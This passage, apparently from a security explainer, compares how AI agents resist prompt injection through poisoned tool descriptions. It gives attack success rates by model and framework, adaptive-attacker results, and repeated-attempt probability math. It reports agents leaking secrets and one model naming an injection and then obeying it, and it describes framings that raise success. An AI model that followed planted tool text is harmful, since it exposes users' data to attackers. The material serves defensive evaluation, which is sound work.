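Five runs per combination is very few. A model that obeyed the planted text 45% of the time would still resist in all five runs about one time in 20. Pooling all 75 runs narrows the range, and by the same standard a model with no leaks has a true leak rate below about 4%. But that estimate holds only if the runs are independent, and they used only one chain and three texts. The two best models resisted those three texts, but they may not resist others that an attacker could write.

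### Poisoned tool descriptions before and after

Tests with malicious servers show how much models' responses to planted instructions have changed. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older models with 32 poisoned tool descriptions, then checked the sandbox for real effects, such as new files. Average attack success rates ranged from 72% against Qwen3 32B to 99.7% against GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instructions in about 90% of runs.

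A filter lowered the rate for GPT-4o only to 84.4%, and the rate for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. Liu and colleagues explain that the descriptions presented the theft as something the tool needed in order to work, so the filter had no obvious malice to detect. Some Claude and DeepSeek models noticed the harm afterwards and tried to undo it, which can restore a deleted file but can't retrieve a contract the agent has already emailed.

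Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test in July 2026, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. They connected each agent to a legitimate server with file and web tools and to a malicious server that delivered the planted text mostly through its tool descriptions. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, but the success rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Successful attacks |
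| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues suggested that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. The results for the newest Claude models in this table contradict that. But a newer model is not necessarily safer, since Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as its predecessor.

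The ranking of two models also reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked in Zhao and colleagues' trials but failed in 14.5% of these runs, while DeepSeek-R1 leaked in three-quarters of the earlier trials but failed in only 3.6% of these runs. The attacks were different, and resistance to text on a web page may not carry over to text in a tool description. DeepSeek-R1 may also have looked resistant because it handled the tools badly. Shaikh and Montaruli can't rule this out because they did not measure how well the models completed ordinary tasks.

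The 22.9% success rate includes runs in which no secret leaked. The test server received the planted secret in 255 runs, or 2.8%, and a request without the secret in another 487. In most of the remaining successes, the model called one of the malicious server's own tools, which only simulated contacting the attacker. A real malicious server would have kept whatever the model put in that call. In 290 runs, the agent only read a protected file.

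In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the planted text as a prompt injection and then made the tool call anyway. A company that finds such a warning in its logs therefore can't assume that the agent stopped.

The software around the models gave them almost no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli tested them in 11 frameworks (libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's interface with no framework. Attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time without a framework, and between 23.4% and 26.1% in eight of the frameworks. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. The rate was only 4.6% in AG2 because it rarely completed the outgoing call, and 16.6% in Pydantic AI because it happened to reject a malicious tool if it had the same name as a legitimate one.

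Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain's developers replied that their library should pass on tool information exactly as it arrives. The maintainers of MCP's development kit cited the host's review of tool calls. The researchers also wrote a simple scanner that rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, but it flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions too.

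### Attackers who adapt

All these tests used fixed texts, many of them based on published attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that newer models may have seen similar texts in training. If so, a low attack success rate shows that a model recognises known attacks, but it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who rewrites a failed attempt, as Simakov did after Cursor's agent refused to look for API keys.

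Whether a model follows planted instructions depends heavily on how they are written. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, instructions in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs, while instructions in Chinese or German that presented the data theft as a compliance step succeeded 66% of the time.

Anthropic tested its models against both fixed and adaptive attacks. For the fixed ones, the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 texts from public competitions, chosen because they worked against several models. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed within a given number of attempts. Its figures exclude the probes but include Anthropic's standard filters for dangerous subjects.

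| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when the model controlled a computer through the screen. No attack succeeded in the scenarios where it called tools, which are the closest to a set of MCP servers.

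For the adaptive test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its attempts. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic published results for an older version of Shade and a stronger one with longer and more varied training. All the models below used extended reasoning.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios breached at least once, with probes |
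| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The last two columns both show results for the stronger attacker. Without probes, it breached 38 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1. The change was most striking for Opus 5, where better training of the attacker raised its success rate from under 3% to over 90% on the same scenarios. Anyone who had chosen Opus 5 for its earlier result would have badly overestimated its resistance.

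The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's filter for cyberattacks flags a request. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and without probes, every successful attack came through it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but the filter determined which requests those were, and they may have been easier to resist. Users get answers from both models, so an attacker only needs to mislead the weaker one.

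Anthropic calls this a stress test with a highly permissive attacker. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with each failure. The high rates therefore don't predict how often attacks succeed in practice, but they do show that a machine can find effective texts for almost every scenario.

Results were better in a browser. Professional testers first developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and these succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. With Auto Mode, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded, but the attacks weren't developed against Auto Mode, so this result doesn't show how well it would resist attacks that were.

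A low failure rate can also come from testing a different kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, but more often when attacks arrived through tools or outside content. Trajectory Labs tested the same model in Codex with planted instructions and also found a much higher failure rate. Figures on planted instructions are therefore more useful to a company that connects tools.

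The results for Fable 5.1 are one version old, because Anthropic has since released a newer model, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What a small rate means after many attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

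1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A single fixed attack succeeds against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
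| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a model becomes ten times as resistant, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. Whether this stops the attack depends on how much effort each attempt takes and how likely the attempts are to be noticed. A thousand planted issues in one small firm's tracker would attract attention, and a staff member would have to ask the agent to read each one. Sending one email to each of a thousand companies takes little effort, and no single company would notice anything unusual. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, the attacker could expect one success on average, though it could be at any of the thousand companies.

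Real attempts are not independent, so repetition helps attackers less than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it controlled a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without safeguards. The formula predicts almost certain success after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist almost every attempt. Seven months later, in Anthropic's September tests of the same kind of computer use, Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1.

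Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If two companies use the same model and host, a text that works at one is more likely to work at the other. The attacker can buy access to the same model, set up similar tools, and test texts in private until one works, then send only that one to the target. The test setup doesn't have to match the target's exactly, since Gray Swan trained the older Shade attacker against earlier Claude models and it still succeeded against newer ones.

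The software firm's estimated risk depends heavily on which attacker it assumes. If its agent reads 20 planted issues in a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is about 2%, and the firm might reasonably decide that splitting every task into two sessions isn't worth the trouble. At 12.8%, the rate for the stronger attacker against Fable 5.1 with probes, the chance of at least one theft is about 94%. The firm's attackers are probably much less well prepared than Shade, but the firm can't measure how much less. The protection from splitting the task doesn't depend on either rate.
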